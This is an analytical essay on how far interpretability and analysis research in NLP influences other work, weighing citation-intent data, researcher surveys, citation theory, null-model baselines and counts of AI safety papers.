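The first case concerns in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct answers in these examples with random ones and found that accuracy on a range of classification tasks barely dropped. The format of the examples, the set of possible answers and the kind of text mattered more.

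Interpretability and analysis findings can give researchers a reason to design a method in a particular way. If correct answers in a prompt's examples matter little, a designer can build examples from unlabelled text, or treat the result as a fault and look for a way to make models rely more on the answers. Mosbach and colleagues report that many new methods for in-context learning cite this kind of analysis.

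The second example is social bias, where Nangia and colleagues (2020) and Nadeem and colleagues (2021) published datasets that test language models for stereotypes. A typical item pairs a stereotyped sentence with a nearly identical one that lacks the stereotype, and the score depends on how often the model assigns the stereotyped version a higher probability. Researchers with a new method for reducing bias can report a model's scores before and after applying it. Many papers that propose such methods cite these datasets.

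Here IA work provides a way to evaluate the method, but the idea for the method may have come from elsewhere. Nobody can show that a method reduces bias without a way to measure it, so this is still a contribution, but it is the same one any good benchmark makes. The labels don't distinguish it from the first kind, because using a dataset counts as a method citation, and a sentence that mentions the dataset and points to a table of scores meets the rule for high influence.

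Mosbach and colleagues name the cited papers in both examples but don't follow any single new method in detail. Their evidence makes it plausible that IA work shaped these methods. To show that a particular method needed an IA finding, or worked better because of it, someone would have to read the papers more closely and probably run experiments.

### Which interpretability work earns the influence

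Min and colleagues changed the prompts and recorded the answers, which is behavioural analysis, and the stereotype datasets compare the probabilities a model gives to sentences. Neither example involves looking inside a model, so the 33% figure is not evidence that mechanistic interpretability leads to new methods.

The team coded 40% of the 50 most cited IA papers as analysis, 32% as evaluation and 20% as explainability, with linguistics and probing at 16% each. Mechanistic interpretability is not among the leading themes, so it presumably applies to at most eight of the papers.

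The papers that researchers name as influences deal with model internals much more often than the most cited papers do. Of the 29 papers that survey respondents mentioned more than once, about a third analyse a model's representations, 24% involve probing, 21% analyse attention (the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words), and 17%, or five papers, are mechanistic. Respondents could name work from anywhere, including blogs and machine-learning conferences, and many of them work on interpretability themselves. Both facts favour mechanistic work, whereas the list of most cited papers is restricted to ACL and EMNLP, which counts against it.

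Studies of internals do sometimes lead to methods. The 2021 EMNLP paper that compared layers to a lookup table led to ways of editing facts in a model. Orgad and colleagues add the example of representation fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a task by adjusting its activations. They say interpretability findings inspired it. These two cases don't show how common such influence is. It could help to sort the 456 papers by which of the ten IA papers influenced them and by whether that paper studies internals. Mosbach and colleagues don't report such a breakdown.

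### Whether the impact is "predominantly conceptual"

Orgad and colleagues later summarized the impact as "predominantly conceptual" and wrote that most citations do not credit the work with any changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Their summary is much less positive than the original paper, which describes many new methods as "based on IA findings".

Citations of interpretability and analysis (IA) papers probably seldom credit a specific change to a model. Background citations outnumber method citations even for the most influential IA papers, and few background citations are likely to credit such a change. But Mosbach and colleagues did not check what citations give credit for in their 2024 study. Semantic Scholar has no category for changes to training or architecture, and they acknowledge as a limitation that they did not consider the context of citations. IA work does, however,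 affect evaluation. Stereotype datasets influence how researchers evaluate models, and evaluation is a main theme in a third of the most cited IA papers.

The citation data do not fully support the word "conceptual". A background citation may mean that an IA paper changed how the citing researchers think about language models, which is conceptual impact, or that its finding prompted a new method, which is practical impact. It may also mean that the researchers needed a reference for a familiar point and barely read the paper, which is hardly impact at all. The intent classifier gives all three the same label, so a majority of background citations cannot show which kind of impact predominates.

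The original summary instead overstates the influence of IA work, because new methods in papers that rely on IA work are not necessarily based on it. The citation data indicate that other researchers mostly cite IA work for context and less often use it as a method or dataset, and that the clearest examples of practical use come from behavioural tests and benchmarks.

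## What NLP researchers say they take from interpretability

People can take ideas from research they never cite, so Mosbach and colleagues supplemented their citation counts with a survey. It ran from 19 March to 7 June 2024 and took about 12 minutes to complete. They advertised it through their own networks, on social media and on NLP mailing lists, and 138 people answered.

PhD students made up 41% of respondents. Twenty-seven respondents were industry researchers, five were full professors, and only one described themselves as an NLP practitioner. The answers therefore concern influence on research and provide almost no evidence about commercial products.

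The team reports that 61% of respondents do not work on interpretability and analysis (IA), but the questionnaire had no direct question about this. The figure seems to be based on a list of research areas, where 54 people ticked "Science of LMs" (language models), a category that covered interpretability along with scaling laws, learning theory and several other subjects. Someone who studies how performance grows with model size would therefore be counted as working on IA. The 61% could also include people who measure social bias in models, even though the questionnaire's definition of IA includes analysing model bias, so some of them probably do IA work.

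### Ideas, mental models and tools

Among outsiders, 60% said IA gives them research ideas, compared with 91% of insiders. Respondents also said it changes how they think about what models can and cannot do (65% of outsiders and 77% of insiders) and helps them explain their own results (59% of outsiders and 64% of insiders). Only nine of the 138 said it doesn't influence their work.

With groups this small, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 15 percentage points. Only the difference in research ideas is clearly larger. Outsiders may learn about models' abilities and limits from IA nearly as often as insiders do, as one would expect if the findings reach people who did not produce them.

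Respondents could also say that IA gives them useful tools for visualising, evaluating or understanding a model. This option comes closest to describing practical use, but Mosbach and colleagues do not report how many respondents chose it.

They also asked how often people use IA concepts in their daily work. The median answer was "sometimes" for outsiders and "often" for insiders. The question's examples included probing, the residual stream and the comparison of layers to a lookup table, so this is some evidence that ideas about models' internals spread too. But "sometimes" is hard to interpret, because a researcher who trains a probe every month and one who occasionally mentions the residual stream in conversation could both choose it.

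### How important respondents think it is

Of 138 respondents, 133 considered interpretability and analysis (IA) research important. The most common reasons were understanding models' capabilities and limitations (90%), explaining models to users (66%), making models more trustworthy (59%) and improving their capabilities (50%). The question made agreement easy because it listed eight reasons why IA might matter and one box for people who thought it did not, so anyone who ticked a single reason could count as a supporter.

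Respondents also rated their agreement with two statements about the previous five years of NLP. Most agreed that progress would have been slower without IA findings, but not that it would have been impossible. Agreement that it would have been slower is weak evidence of IA's importance, since researchers would probably say the same of any active subfield. One respondent objected that such questions don't compare IA with other work, and that IA may do some good and still be a poor use of limited time and money. Mosbach and colleagues answer that their citation analysis makes this comparison. But it compares how often people cite different subfields, which cannot show how much progress each one contributed. They could have asked about the same two statements for machine translation or summarization as a comparison.

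The survey left "progress" undefined to get respondents' own intuitions. One respondent may have had benchmark scores in mind and another a better understanding of language. For the second respondent, the claim that progress depends on interpretability and analysis research is close to true by definition.

Seventy-two percent of respondents rated IA "very important" for work on societal implications and bias, and 63% did so for work on factuality and reasoning. For multilingual work, multimodal work and LLM engineering, the most common answer was "somewhat important". Engineering was rated lowest, with 31% saying IA was not important for it.

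The questionnaire's wording probably influenced both ends of this ranking. Its definition of IA included the analysis of model bias, so respondents who rated IA as important for work on bias were partly rating bias research as important to itself. Earlier in the form, the team had described LLM engineering as distributed training and inference on different hardware, training dynamics and unstable optimisation. Few people would expect a study of attention or stereotypes to help run a model across many chips. Respondents may still see a use for IA in designing or training models more generally, since half of them chose better capabilities as a reason for its importance.

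### Why insiders rate its effect lower

Respondents who work on IA rated its effect on progress lower than those who don't. So did respondents who read more IA than other NLP research and those who use its concepts often or always. These groups overlap heavily, so the three results are not independent.

Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the field better and judge it more accurately. Alternatively, the two groups may be judging different papers. Insiders read many ordinary IA papers, while outsiders mostly encounter the well-known ones, which are likely to be better or more useful. They also mention possible differences in research experience and in what people mean by progress.

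The result is surprising because interpretability researchers are accustomed to reactions "that range from skepticism to dismissal", as Potts (2025) writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Self-selection could explain why the outsiders in the survey were so favorable. Interpretability researchers have a reason to answer a questionnaire about their own field whatever they think of it, but an outsider who thinks the field is useless has little reason to spend 12 minutes on one. If so, the outsiders who answered are unusually sympathetic, and the gap is weak evidence about NLP researchers in general.

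The team tried to limit this bias by using public mailing lists and the contacts of researchers at four institutions. They acknowledge that the sample may still be unrepresentative. The respondents they thank by name include both Potts and David Bau, who later defended curiosity-driven interpretability.

### What respondents find missing

Forty-two people answered an optional question about what IA research lacks. About ten wanted a unified understanding or a bigger picture. One wrote that "the focus should be on climbing the right hill towards a higher level understanding", and not on interesting individual behaviours. The next most common complaints were that the work is not useful in practice, does not improve models and lacks actionability. Orgad and colleagues later proposed actionability as a standard for the field. About four said that researchers do not agree on which methods to trust,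 which makes it unclear how to evaluate the work. Others wanted more user studies and more collaboration with experts from other disciplines.

Six people explained why they thought IA was unimportant. Several believed that good models need only scale and performance, and that IA matters for understanding models but not for building them. They also complained, as supporters did, that IA work is hard to act on and that its results do not carry over to larger models.

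### Understanding for its own sake

Some respondents who objected to the survey's premise simply valued IA as science. One wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Others thought people in NLP define utility and progress too narrowly, in terms of performance. One blamed "extrinsic sociological factors in the broader field of AI" for this. Mosbach and colleagues sympathise, and expect that the emphasis on performance could change as robustness and fairness come to matter more.

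These objections are not equally strong. A person can reject benchmark scores as the measure of usefulness and still expect IA to be useful in other ways, such as revealing unfair behaviour. The claim that understanding needs no further use is bolder. On this view, a correct account of how GPT-2 makes verbs agree with nouns is a success even if nobody builds anything with it.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise researchers for producing explanation methods without establishing whom they help, but exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. The exemption covers only work that researchers present in that way. Someone who seeks funding because her research will make AI safer has promised a use, and others can fairly ask whether it has appeared.

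A more serious difficulty is that explanations can be wrong. Engineers tend to notice when a tool fails, but a mistaken explanation may go uncorrected for years if nobody relies on it. Nanda and his team aim to check curiosity-driven work after two weeks, with a task that shows whether it has found something "true and useful". However, researchers can test whether an explanation is true even if it isn't useful. For example, an account of verb agreement predicts what will happen when a researcher patches a particular component, so an experiment can refute the account without helping anyone improve a model. People who value understanding for its own sake need strict tests like this, but they don't need to show that engineers use the results.

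The survey gives mixed support to those who see understanding as the aim of interpretability research. By that standard, the 65% of outsiders whose view of models has changed are evidence of success, if the change was an improvement. But the most common complaint was the lack of a unified picture, which is a failure by the standards of science rather than engineering.

### People who use explanation methods

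Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods to describe a recent project that used one. Fifteen said the methods had helped significantly, and another 11 said moderately. But 13 had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow, and 15 did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Eight had not tested whether the explanations reflected the model's behaviour or had assumed that they did.

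People who cannot tell whether an explanation is correct will struggle to judge how much it helped. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. They also acknowledge that satisfied users may have been more willing to take part.

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) reported a more negative result in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*. They contacted 94 experts and interviewed 15 people from industry and academia between December 2023 and September 2024. Eleven of the 15 said that the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. Much of the difference may come from the questions asked. About three-quarters of the other group said that explanations had helped, which can be true even of a method that is not sufficient.

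Neither study reveals much about mechanistic interpretability. Most participants used attribution methods, and all 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed used ones that measure how changing the input affects the prediction.

### What AI safety researchers consider promising

The NLP survey is also a poor guide to uptake in AI safety. Twenty-one respondents ticked "Safety", but the questionnaire described this category as security, privacy, misinformation and adversarial attacks. It listed scalable oversight under evaluation, and Mosbach and colleagues report no separate results for respondents who chose either category.

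Two projects consulted people in AI safety but asked about their priorities rather than their use of interpretability research. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 people, who were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations, and governance research. The write-up includes a caution to take the results lightly because the interviews were not a systematic survey of a representative sample.

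O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated areas from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The team multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score and ranked the 76 of 105 areas that received at least three ratings of each kind.

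The table shows the areas most relevant to interpretability, with the number of ratings in brackets. Developmental interpretability studies how a model's internal structure forms during training.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of LLM reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 12 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 13 |
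| Pretraining alterations to improve interpretability | 4.00 (5) | 3.80 (5) | 27 |
| Developmental interpretability | 3.75 (8) | 3.29 (7) | 50 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 55 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 60 |

Experts seem to have seen more promise in checking and applying existing methods than in further analysis of features and circuits. Checking and applying existing methods was also among the five areas with the least disagreement, while feature and circuit analysis had the second most. The published average and variance imply that at least two of the seven people who rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis gave it the highest possible score, and at least one gave it the lowest. A 95% interval around that average runs from about 1.8 to the top of the scale, so its rank of 60 means very little.

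O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited experts who had written the papers used as examples of each area, and they asked respondents to rate only subjects they knew. Most of the ratings in the table therefore probably come from people who work on interpretability or close to it. The ratings don't show what other safety researchers think of the field or whether they use its findings.

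## Why citation counts can misstate influence

A researcher may cite an interpretability paper because it gave her the idea for her project or because a reviewer told her to, and a citation database records the same link in both cases. She may also use an idea from interpretability research without citing anyone.

### Why researchers cite

*What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019), a review of 41 studies, describes two main theories of why researchers cite. The normative theory, proposed by the sociologist Robert Merton in 1973, holds that scientists cite mainly to give credit to their peers. If that is right, a paper's citation count shows how many later papers drew on it. Social constructivists argue that scientists also cite to persuade, because a reference to a respected paper makes a claim look solid and helps defend it. In that case, the count partly measures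 how useful a paper is as support for other people's claims.

An NLP paper might begin by saying that language models are hard to interpret, then cite five interpretability and analysis (IA) papers. According to the normative theory, the researchers cited those papers because they learned something from them, while a constructivist would suspect that they did so to make their opening sentence look respectable.

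Small surveys suggest that both theories are partly right. Tahamtan and Bornmann describe one in which psychologists and biologists most often cited work for general background (37.3%), followed by conceptual ideas (31.0%) and methods and data (13.4%). In another, French chemists had purely social reasons for only 20 of 1,410 references. Citing only to flatter therefore seems rare, but many citations do not reflect a substantial intellectual debt.

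In a review of studies of people's motives for citing, Bornmann and Daniel (2008) considered the results "scarcely reliable", because the designs vary widely and the results can hardly be replicated. They nevertheless found evidence that motives don't vary so randomly that citation would "lose its role as a reliable measure of impact". This defence is strongest for large groups of papers, in which unusual motives tend to average out, and is weak for a single paper with 12 citations.

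### How often a citation marks real influence

Researchers know best whether a reference influenced their own paper. In early 2018, for *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (2022), Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues emailed 63,049 researchers who had published a paper in 2015 and asked each about two works that the paper cited. They received 9,380 completed surveys covering 17,154 references. Respondents rated each reference's influence on their research choices from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without it) to 5 (it motivated the entire project).

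After the team excluded self-citations, 53.6% of references scored 1 or 2. A reference that scored 2 typically added about a sentence to the discussion. Only 17.6% scored 4 or 5, meaning they had shaped a core part of the citing paper, such as its theory or method.

Studies of NLP papers give similar figures. Valenzuela and colleagues judged 14.6% of citations important, and Tahamtan and Bornmann report another study that found 10.3% of about 3,100 references in 100 papers were influential. The definitions differ, but all three studies put the share of very important citations between 10% and 20%.

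The 17.6% is probably a little low for citations in general. Teplitskiy and colleagues sampled evenly from the least cited papers to the most cited, but most citations go to highly cited papers, and those citations were more often influential. The estimated chance of major influence was 6.2% for a reference with a single citation, 15.6% for one with 1,000, and 20.6% for one with 10,000. The study didn't include computer science, although it did include linguistics and electrical engineering.

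Raw counts understate the lead of the most influential papers, because citations to highly cited papers are more likely to reflect major influence. Interpolating between the figures above gives a chance of about 8.5% for each citation to a paper with 10 citations. A thousand citations to one famous paper would then include roughly 150 that reflect major influence, while a thousand spread over 100 papers with 10 citations each would include about 85. The Citation Success Index understates that lead further because it ignores how far ahead a paper is.

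*Status drives how we cite* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reported that researchers had discovered 58.2% of their references before a project began or in its early stages. The other 42% were found too late to motivate the project. Researchers knew less about the contents of references they found later, and said those references had influenced them less.

### Prestige, copying, criticism and growth

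*Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) describes how researchers, who cannot read everything, use citation counts to choose what to read. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested the effect of seeing these counts with an experiment inside their survey. A random 15% of respondents saw a reference's citation count before rating its quality. Seeing the count lowered their ratings of papers in the less cited half and made little difference to their ratings of the others. The effect was small, but the respondents had already cited the papers, and someone new to a paper may rely on the count more.

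A researcher's reputation has a similar effect, but it is hard to separate from quality because famous researchers may simply write better papers. MIT News reports that Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang addressed this by following papers that scientists had published before they became prominent, so the papers stayed the same while the scientists' reputations changed. Citations to these papers ran 12% above the expected level after the Howard Hughes Medical Institute gave the scientists a prestigious appointment, according to The Hospitalist's *Researcher status affects paper popularity, study suggests*.

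IA papers from 2023 had perhaps a quarter more citations than machine translation papers. A 12% boost would account for about half of that lead if IA papers came disproportionately from famous groups. It is unclear whether they do, and the 12% figure comes from biomedicine.

However, the extra attention that prestige brings can produce real influence. If engineers read a well-known company's paper closely and change their plans as a result, the paper has influenced them, even if an equally good paper by unknown researchers went unread. Prestige therefore weakens citations more as evidence of quality than as evidence of influence.

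Researchers also cite papers they haven't read. The 2020 version of the study by Teplitskiy and colleagues mentions Simkin and Roychowdhury's research on mistakes in reference lists as evidence that many do this. When the same misprint turns up in several papers, the later researchers probably copied the reference. This seems especially likely in interpretability papers, where a stock sentence about models being black boxes needs a few references and researchers can easily take them from an earlier paper with the same sentence.

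A citation can also express disagreement, but nobody has a dependable estimate of how often this happens. In the studies that Tahamtan and Bornmann review, critical citations range from about 3% of the total in a study of the humanities and social sciences to 30% in a small study of engineering papers. Of 2,120 citations sampled from NLP, 128 (6%) pointed out a weakness in the cited work. In interpretability, Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights do not explain a model's predictions, and Wiegreffe and Pinter challenged their argument. A researcher who cites both papers to show that the question is contested adds one to each paper's citation count, regardless of which side she thinks is right.

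Growth in the citing field has a more predictable effect. Suppose NLP researchers publish 1,000 papers a year and 10% of them cite one IA paper each, for a total of 100 citations. If output doubles and the share stays at 10%, IA will receive 200 citations a year even though the field is no more interested in it than before. Comparing tracks within the same year, as Mosbach and colleagues did, removes most of this problem because every track has the same growing audience. It doesn't remove the effect of growth within IA, because IA researchers supply more than a third of the citations that IA receives from ACL and EMNLP papers with known tracks.

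### Influence that leaves no citation

Merton also described how success can reduce a paper's citations. In what he called "obliteration by incorporation," an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without naming its source. For example, biologists mention the double helix without citing Watson and Crick.

Writers may increasingly use the term "residual stream" without citing a source. Researchers at Anthropic popularised the term in a 2021 article on Transformer Circuits, the company's website for interpretability research. An engineer whose readers already know the term has little reason to cite the article.

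Admirers of any neglected paper can use obliteration to excuse its low citation count, so the claim that everyone has absorbed its ideas needs evidence. For the residual stream, someone could search the full text of recent papers and count those that use the phrase without citing its source. This would be a rough measure because it would include papers that use the phrase but not the theory behind it, and the method wouldn't work for ideas that have no distinctive name.

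Some kinds of research probably have more uncited influence than others. Researchers who report scores on a dataset have to name it for the scores to make sense, but they can change how they think about what layers do without citing the paper that influenced them. Citation counts therefore favour benchmarks, such as the datasets that test for stereotypes, over explanations of how models work. This is one reason not to read too much into the small number of mechanistic papers among the most cited IA work.

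Companies can use interpretability without publishing anything. If an engineer trains a probe to find a fault in a product, perhaps only her colleagues will hear about it. Interpretability research could also affect policy, regulation or users' trust without being cited, and Mosbach and colleagues chose not to measure those effects.

Some findings are useful because they stop people from doing something. A team might plan to pay experts to correct the worked examples in its prompts, then read that random answers in such examples barely reduce accuracy on many tasks. If the team drops the plan, the finding has saved it money, but the team won't write a paper that cites it. Negative results about interpretability methods can likewise stop people who had intended to use those methods.

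### Work outside the databases

Much mechanistic interpretability research appears on Transformer Circuits, or on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two online forums where many AI safety researchers write. Citation databases handle this material poorly, so counts can miss the influence of posts on papers and of papers on posts. If Semantic Scholar has no record of a forum post, a reference to that post produces no link. A database that doesn't index posts also lacks their citations of papers.

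A participant in one online discussion compared AI companies' interpretability research using citation counts from a quick Semantic Scholar search. The participant warned that Anthropic's counts would be affected because the company doesn't use arXiv, the main server for machine-learning preprints. That is true of much of Anthropic's interpretability work, though the company did post its sleeper agent paper on arXiv. The participant still expected Anthropic and Google DeepMind to rank above OpenAI on almost any definition of interpretability. That confidence must have come largely from knowing the field, because the counts alone could not justify it.

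These gaps probably make mechanistic work look less influential than conference papers of similar importance. It is less clear whether they hide much influence outside interpretability. Some readers of these forums work on other areas of AI safety, and their use of the research is the kind of influence a citation count should include. But others are interpretability researchers, and adding their citations would mostly raise the share of citations from within interpretability.

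### Two interpretability communities

Interpretability researchers don't form a single community, which complicates any count of outside citations. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe NLP and mechanistic interpretability communities that developed in parallel. They argue that this divide explains why "mechanistic" has four meanings. In the narrowest technical sense, mechanistic work must make a causal claim, while a looser technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The word can also refer to a cultural movement or to all interpretability research.

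The share of citations that come from outside mechanistic interpretability depends on how a study defines the field. Suppose an NLP researcher who trains probes cites a paper on circuits. The citation comes from inside the field if mechanistic interpretability covers all work on model internals, but from outside if it covers only causal work or only work by members of the movement. Using the same data, a critic could choose the broad definition to argue that mechanistic researchers talk mostly to one another, and a defender could choose a narrow one to argue that they don't.

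The divide also makes missing citations hard to interpret. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), many NLP researchers initially criticised mechanistic researchers for "rediscovering" methods that NLP had already adopted and refined. Mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. A missing citation would hide real influence if they had learned a method from NLP colleagues and forgotten its source, but not if they had developed it independently. The citation graph looks the same in both cases, and similarity between two methods is only weak evidence of uncited influence. To tell the cases apart, one would need to know what the later researchers had read or heard.

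### What chance alone predicts

It is hard to tell whether a number of citations is large or small without knowing how many to expect if researchers ignored the subject of what they cite. A null model provides that baseline. The simplest one needs only the number of references that field A makes and the size of field B:

expected citations from A to B = references made by A × papers in B / all papers

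The ACL and EMNLP papers with known tracks give an example. The 83 papers in the large language model (LLM) track cite IA papers about 81 times, which is 11.2% of their references to papers in this set. They must therefore make about 723 such references in total. IA accounts for 477 of the 6,994 papers, so if the LLM researchers chose papers at random, the expected number of citations to IA would be

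723 × 477 / 6,994 ≈ 49

The actual count of 81 citations to IA is about 1.6 times what chance predicts. Sentiment analysis papers make about 1,850 references to papers in the set, so chance predicts about 126 citations to IA. They make 24, roughly a fifth of that. The raw counts differ by a factor of a little over three, but relative to chance the two tracks differ by a factor of nearly nine.

Random variation is unlikely to explain either result. If each reference were an independent choice, the number of citations from the LLM track would fall between about 36 and 63 in 95% of cases. The true range is wider because a researcher who cites one probing paper is likely to cite others, but the sentiment figure is too far below its baseline for this to make much difference.

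The formula assumes that every paper is equally likely to be cited. A stricter null model keeps the number of citations each paper receives and randomises only where they come from. If IA papers received 20% more citations than the average paper, the expected number from the LLM track would rise from 49 to 59. The simpler model tests whether LLM researchers cite IA more than its size would suggest, for any reason, while the stricter one adjusts for IA's general popularity to test whether they have a particular interest in it. Both models should also account for publication dates.

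### Counting collaborations instead

Some researchers count collaborations instead of citations. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses co-authorship at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. Roytburg and Miller argue that co-authorship shows full engagement with someone else's research agenda, while citations are a noisy and imperfect sign of how a work was received. Citations also have a direction, which makes it harder to measure the separation between two communities, and AI papers have many authors, so there are plenty of collaborations to count.

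Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Their network contains 1,233 people who published only on safety and 1,003 who published only on ethics. If these people chose partners at random, about 50% of collaborations would still stay within one group, so the right baseline for the 83.1% figure is 50%. Roytburg and Miller confirmed that chance could not explain the difference. They repeatedly shuffled the labels on researchers, and they also rewired the network while keeping each person's number of links the same.

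Another 2,328 people, about half of the network, published in both fields. The reported percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network are consistent only if the calculation leaves these people out or assigns each to one field. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to connect the two fields. The network also excludes people with only one paper in the data, who make up 78% of authors.

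Co-authorship would be a poor measure of the uptake of interpretability research. The researchers who turned the lookup-table idea into ways of editing facts could do so by reading the 2021 paper, without working with the people who wrote it. A co-authorship graph would miss this kind of use, which the field's defenders point to. It also cannot show which way ideas travelled, because a link between an interpretability researcher and an evaluation researcher has no direction. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, partly to avoid counting the same paper twice, so their data has gaps similar to those in citation studies. Co-authorship is better suited to their own question of how separate two communities are than to the question of which one uses the other's findings.

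### What a count can support

Counts of outside citations can support a rough estimate of how often IA work had a major influence. Among papers with known tracks, IA papers received 1,437 citations from outside IA. If 10% to 18% of these reflect major influence, as studies of citing suggest, then IA work shaped a core part of a non-IA paper about 150 to 250 times. The set contains 6,517 non-IA papers, so IA papers from the same two conferences shaped a core part of at most 2% to 4% of them. The estimate assumes that IA citations reflect major influence about as often as citations in other fields do. It also leaves out IA work published elsewhere, so the share of NLP papers shaped in this way by any interpretability work is probably higher.

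Citation counts are more reliable as evidence of relative attention. LLM researchers cite IA nine times as much as sentiment researchers do, a difference that prestige or copied references could hardly explain. Much smaller differences, such as IA's lead over machine translation in 2023, are less reliable.

A low citation count is evidence of little use when users would have had to cite the work. If a dataset has been public for five years and almost nobody cites it, other researchers have almost certainly not used it in published work. An explanation of how a circuit works could have just as few citations and still have changed how people design their experiments. The only way to find out is to ask them or read their papers closely.

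## The place of interpretability in counts of AI safety research

Counting citations between two fields requires a list of the papers in each. Researchers have compiled such lists for AI safety mainly by searching for keywords, using software to group papers that cite one another, or having a language model categorize each paper from its abstract. Interpretability's share of safety research ranges from 28% to 56% across the counts that report it, and much of the variation comes from how each team defines interpretability and safety.

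### Clusters of papers that cite one another

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University runs a Map of Science that groups papers into clusters by their citations. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) searched the map for research on interpretability, robustness (how well systems withstand attacks and unfamiliar conditions) and reward learning (having a model infer its goal from people instead of giving it a fixed one).

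Their keywords for interpretability were "transparency" and any word starting with "interpretab" or "explainab". They kept the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they narrowed these to 13. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from those 13 and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

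Two of the eight were about interpretability. One had 3,521 papers on making models easier to interpret, and the other had 1,483 on extracting decision rules from neural networks. Together they made up 33% of the total. Their most cited paper, a 2014 study of image-recognition networks, had more than twice as many citations as the next, so the 33% mostly reflects research from before the work on language models that people argue about today.

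One of the clusters Toner and Acharya dropped contained 548 papers, mostly on NLP. Some were about how neural networks represent language, the subject of many probing studies, but others were about building and testing language systems. They estimated that 16% of the papers were relevant and called this figure especially tentative.

Dropping this cluster shows a bias in the method. The software groups each paper with those it has the most citation links to, so interpretability work with close ties to NLP can end up in an NLP cluster. Work that mainly cites other interpretability papers is more likely to form a cluster of its own. Citation clusters therefore tend to undercount interpretability work where it is closest to other fields, which is where one would look for uptake.

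### Keywords

Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, built a collection of 5,199 papers on explainable AI, a label that overlaps heavily with interpretability. He searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "explainability", "saliency" and "feature importance", and required at least two matches. The search was carefully tuned, and in a random sample of 100 results, 99 belonged in the collection. But it found only 3,101 papers, about 60% of the final total. He found the rest through other people's reading lists and by following citations to and from the papers he already had.

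The search terms also favour some kinds of interpretability. Jacovi's list includes several names for attribution methods but not "probing", "circuit" or "neuron". A paper whose abstract contains "mechanistic interpretability" and no other term on the list would match only once, so the search would miss it.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) uses keywords to track topics across 80,814 papers from five conferences. Its software picks out the most representative phrases from each paper's title and any author-supplied keywords, then merges variants into standard labels. The number of papers labelled as mechanistic interpretability rose from 13 in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, but the 2025 papers were only 0.5% of the 19,800 that the five conferences accepted that year.

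The count of 100 probably misses much of the relevant work. It is best read as the number of papers labeled "mechanistic interpretability". "Interpretability" is a separate label, and a paper on sparse autoencoders may not use the longer phrase in its title or keywords.

Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that the topic could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. They flagged it with a rule for finding recent, fast-growing topics present at several conferences. When they tested the rule on data up to 2022, 27% of the topics it flagged went on to at least triple, compared with 13.5% of all topics.

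CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) combines keywords with human judgement in its Research Almanac. Its staff labelled a set of articles as safety research or not, then chose rules, mostly involving keywords, that reproduced these labels with at least 74% precision. They used the rules to label a much larger set, trained a classifier on it, and ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in their database.

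ETO deliberately defines safety broadly, as any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. The definition explicitly includes explainability, robustness and unwanted bias. ETO's Almanac credits American organisations with 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide.

The Almanac's tables of countries and organisations don't separate interpretability from other AI safety research. An earlier summary, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, lists explainable machine learning as one of the notable clusters and reports that the average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. That average also covers robustness, bias and other topics, so it doesn't show how often people cite interpretability research.

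### Labelling abstracts with language models

A language model can classify papers by a written definition, which helps with ambiguous words such as "alignment", which can refer to human values or to lining up two images. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten machine-learning, NLP and AI ethics conferences. Its main subject is how safety research treats racial harm, and its yearly figures for interpretability are in an appendix.

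The first model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. When unsure, it was supposed to choose safety or ethics. A second model removed papers in which safety was only a minor topic and assigned each of the others a main subdomain, such as interpretability or scalable oversight. This left 2,182 safety papers, of which 761 (35%) were on interpretability. These and 18 papers on monitoring form a group called "interpretability and understanding".

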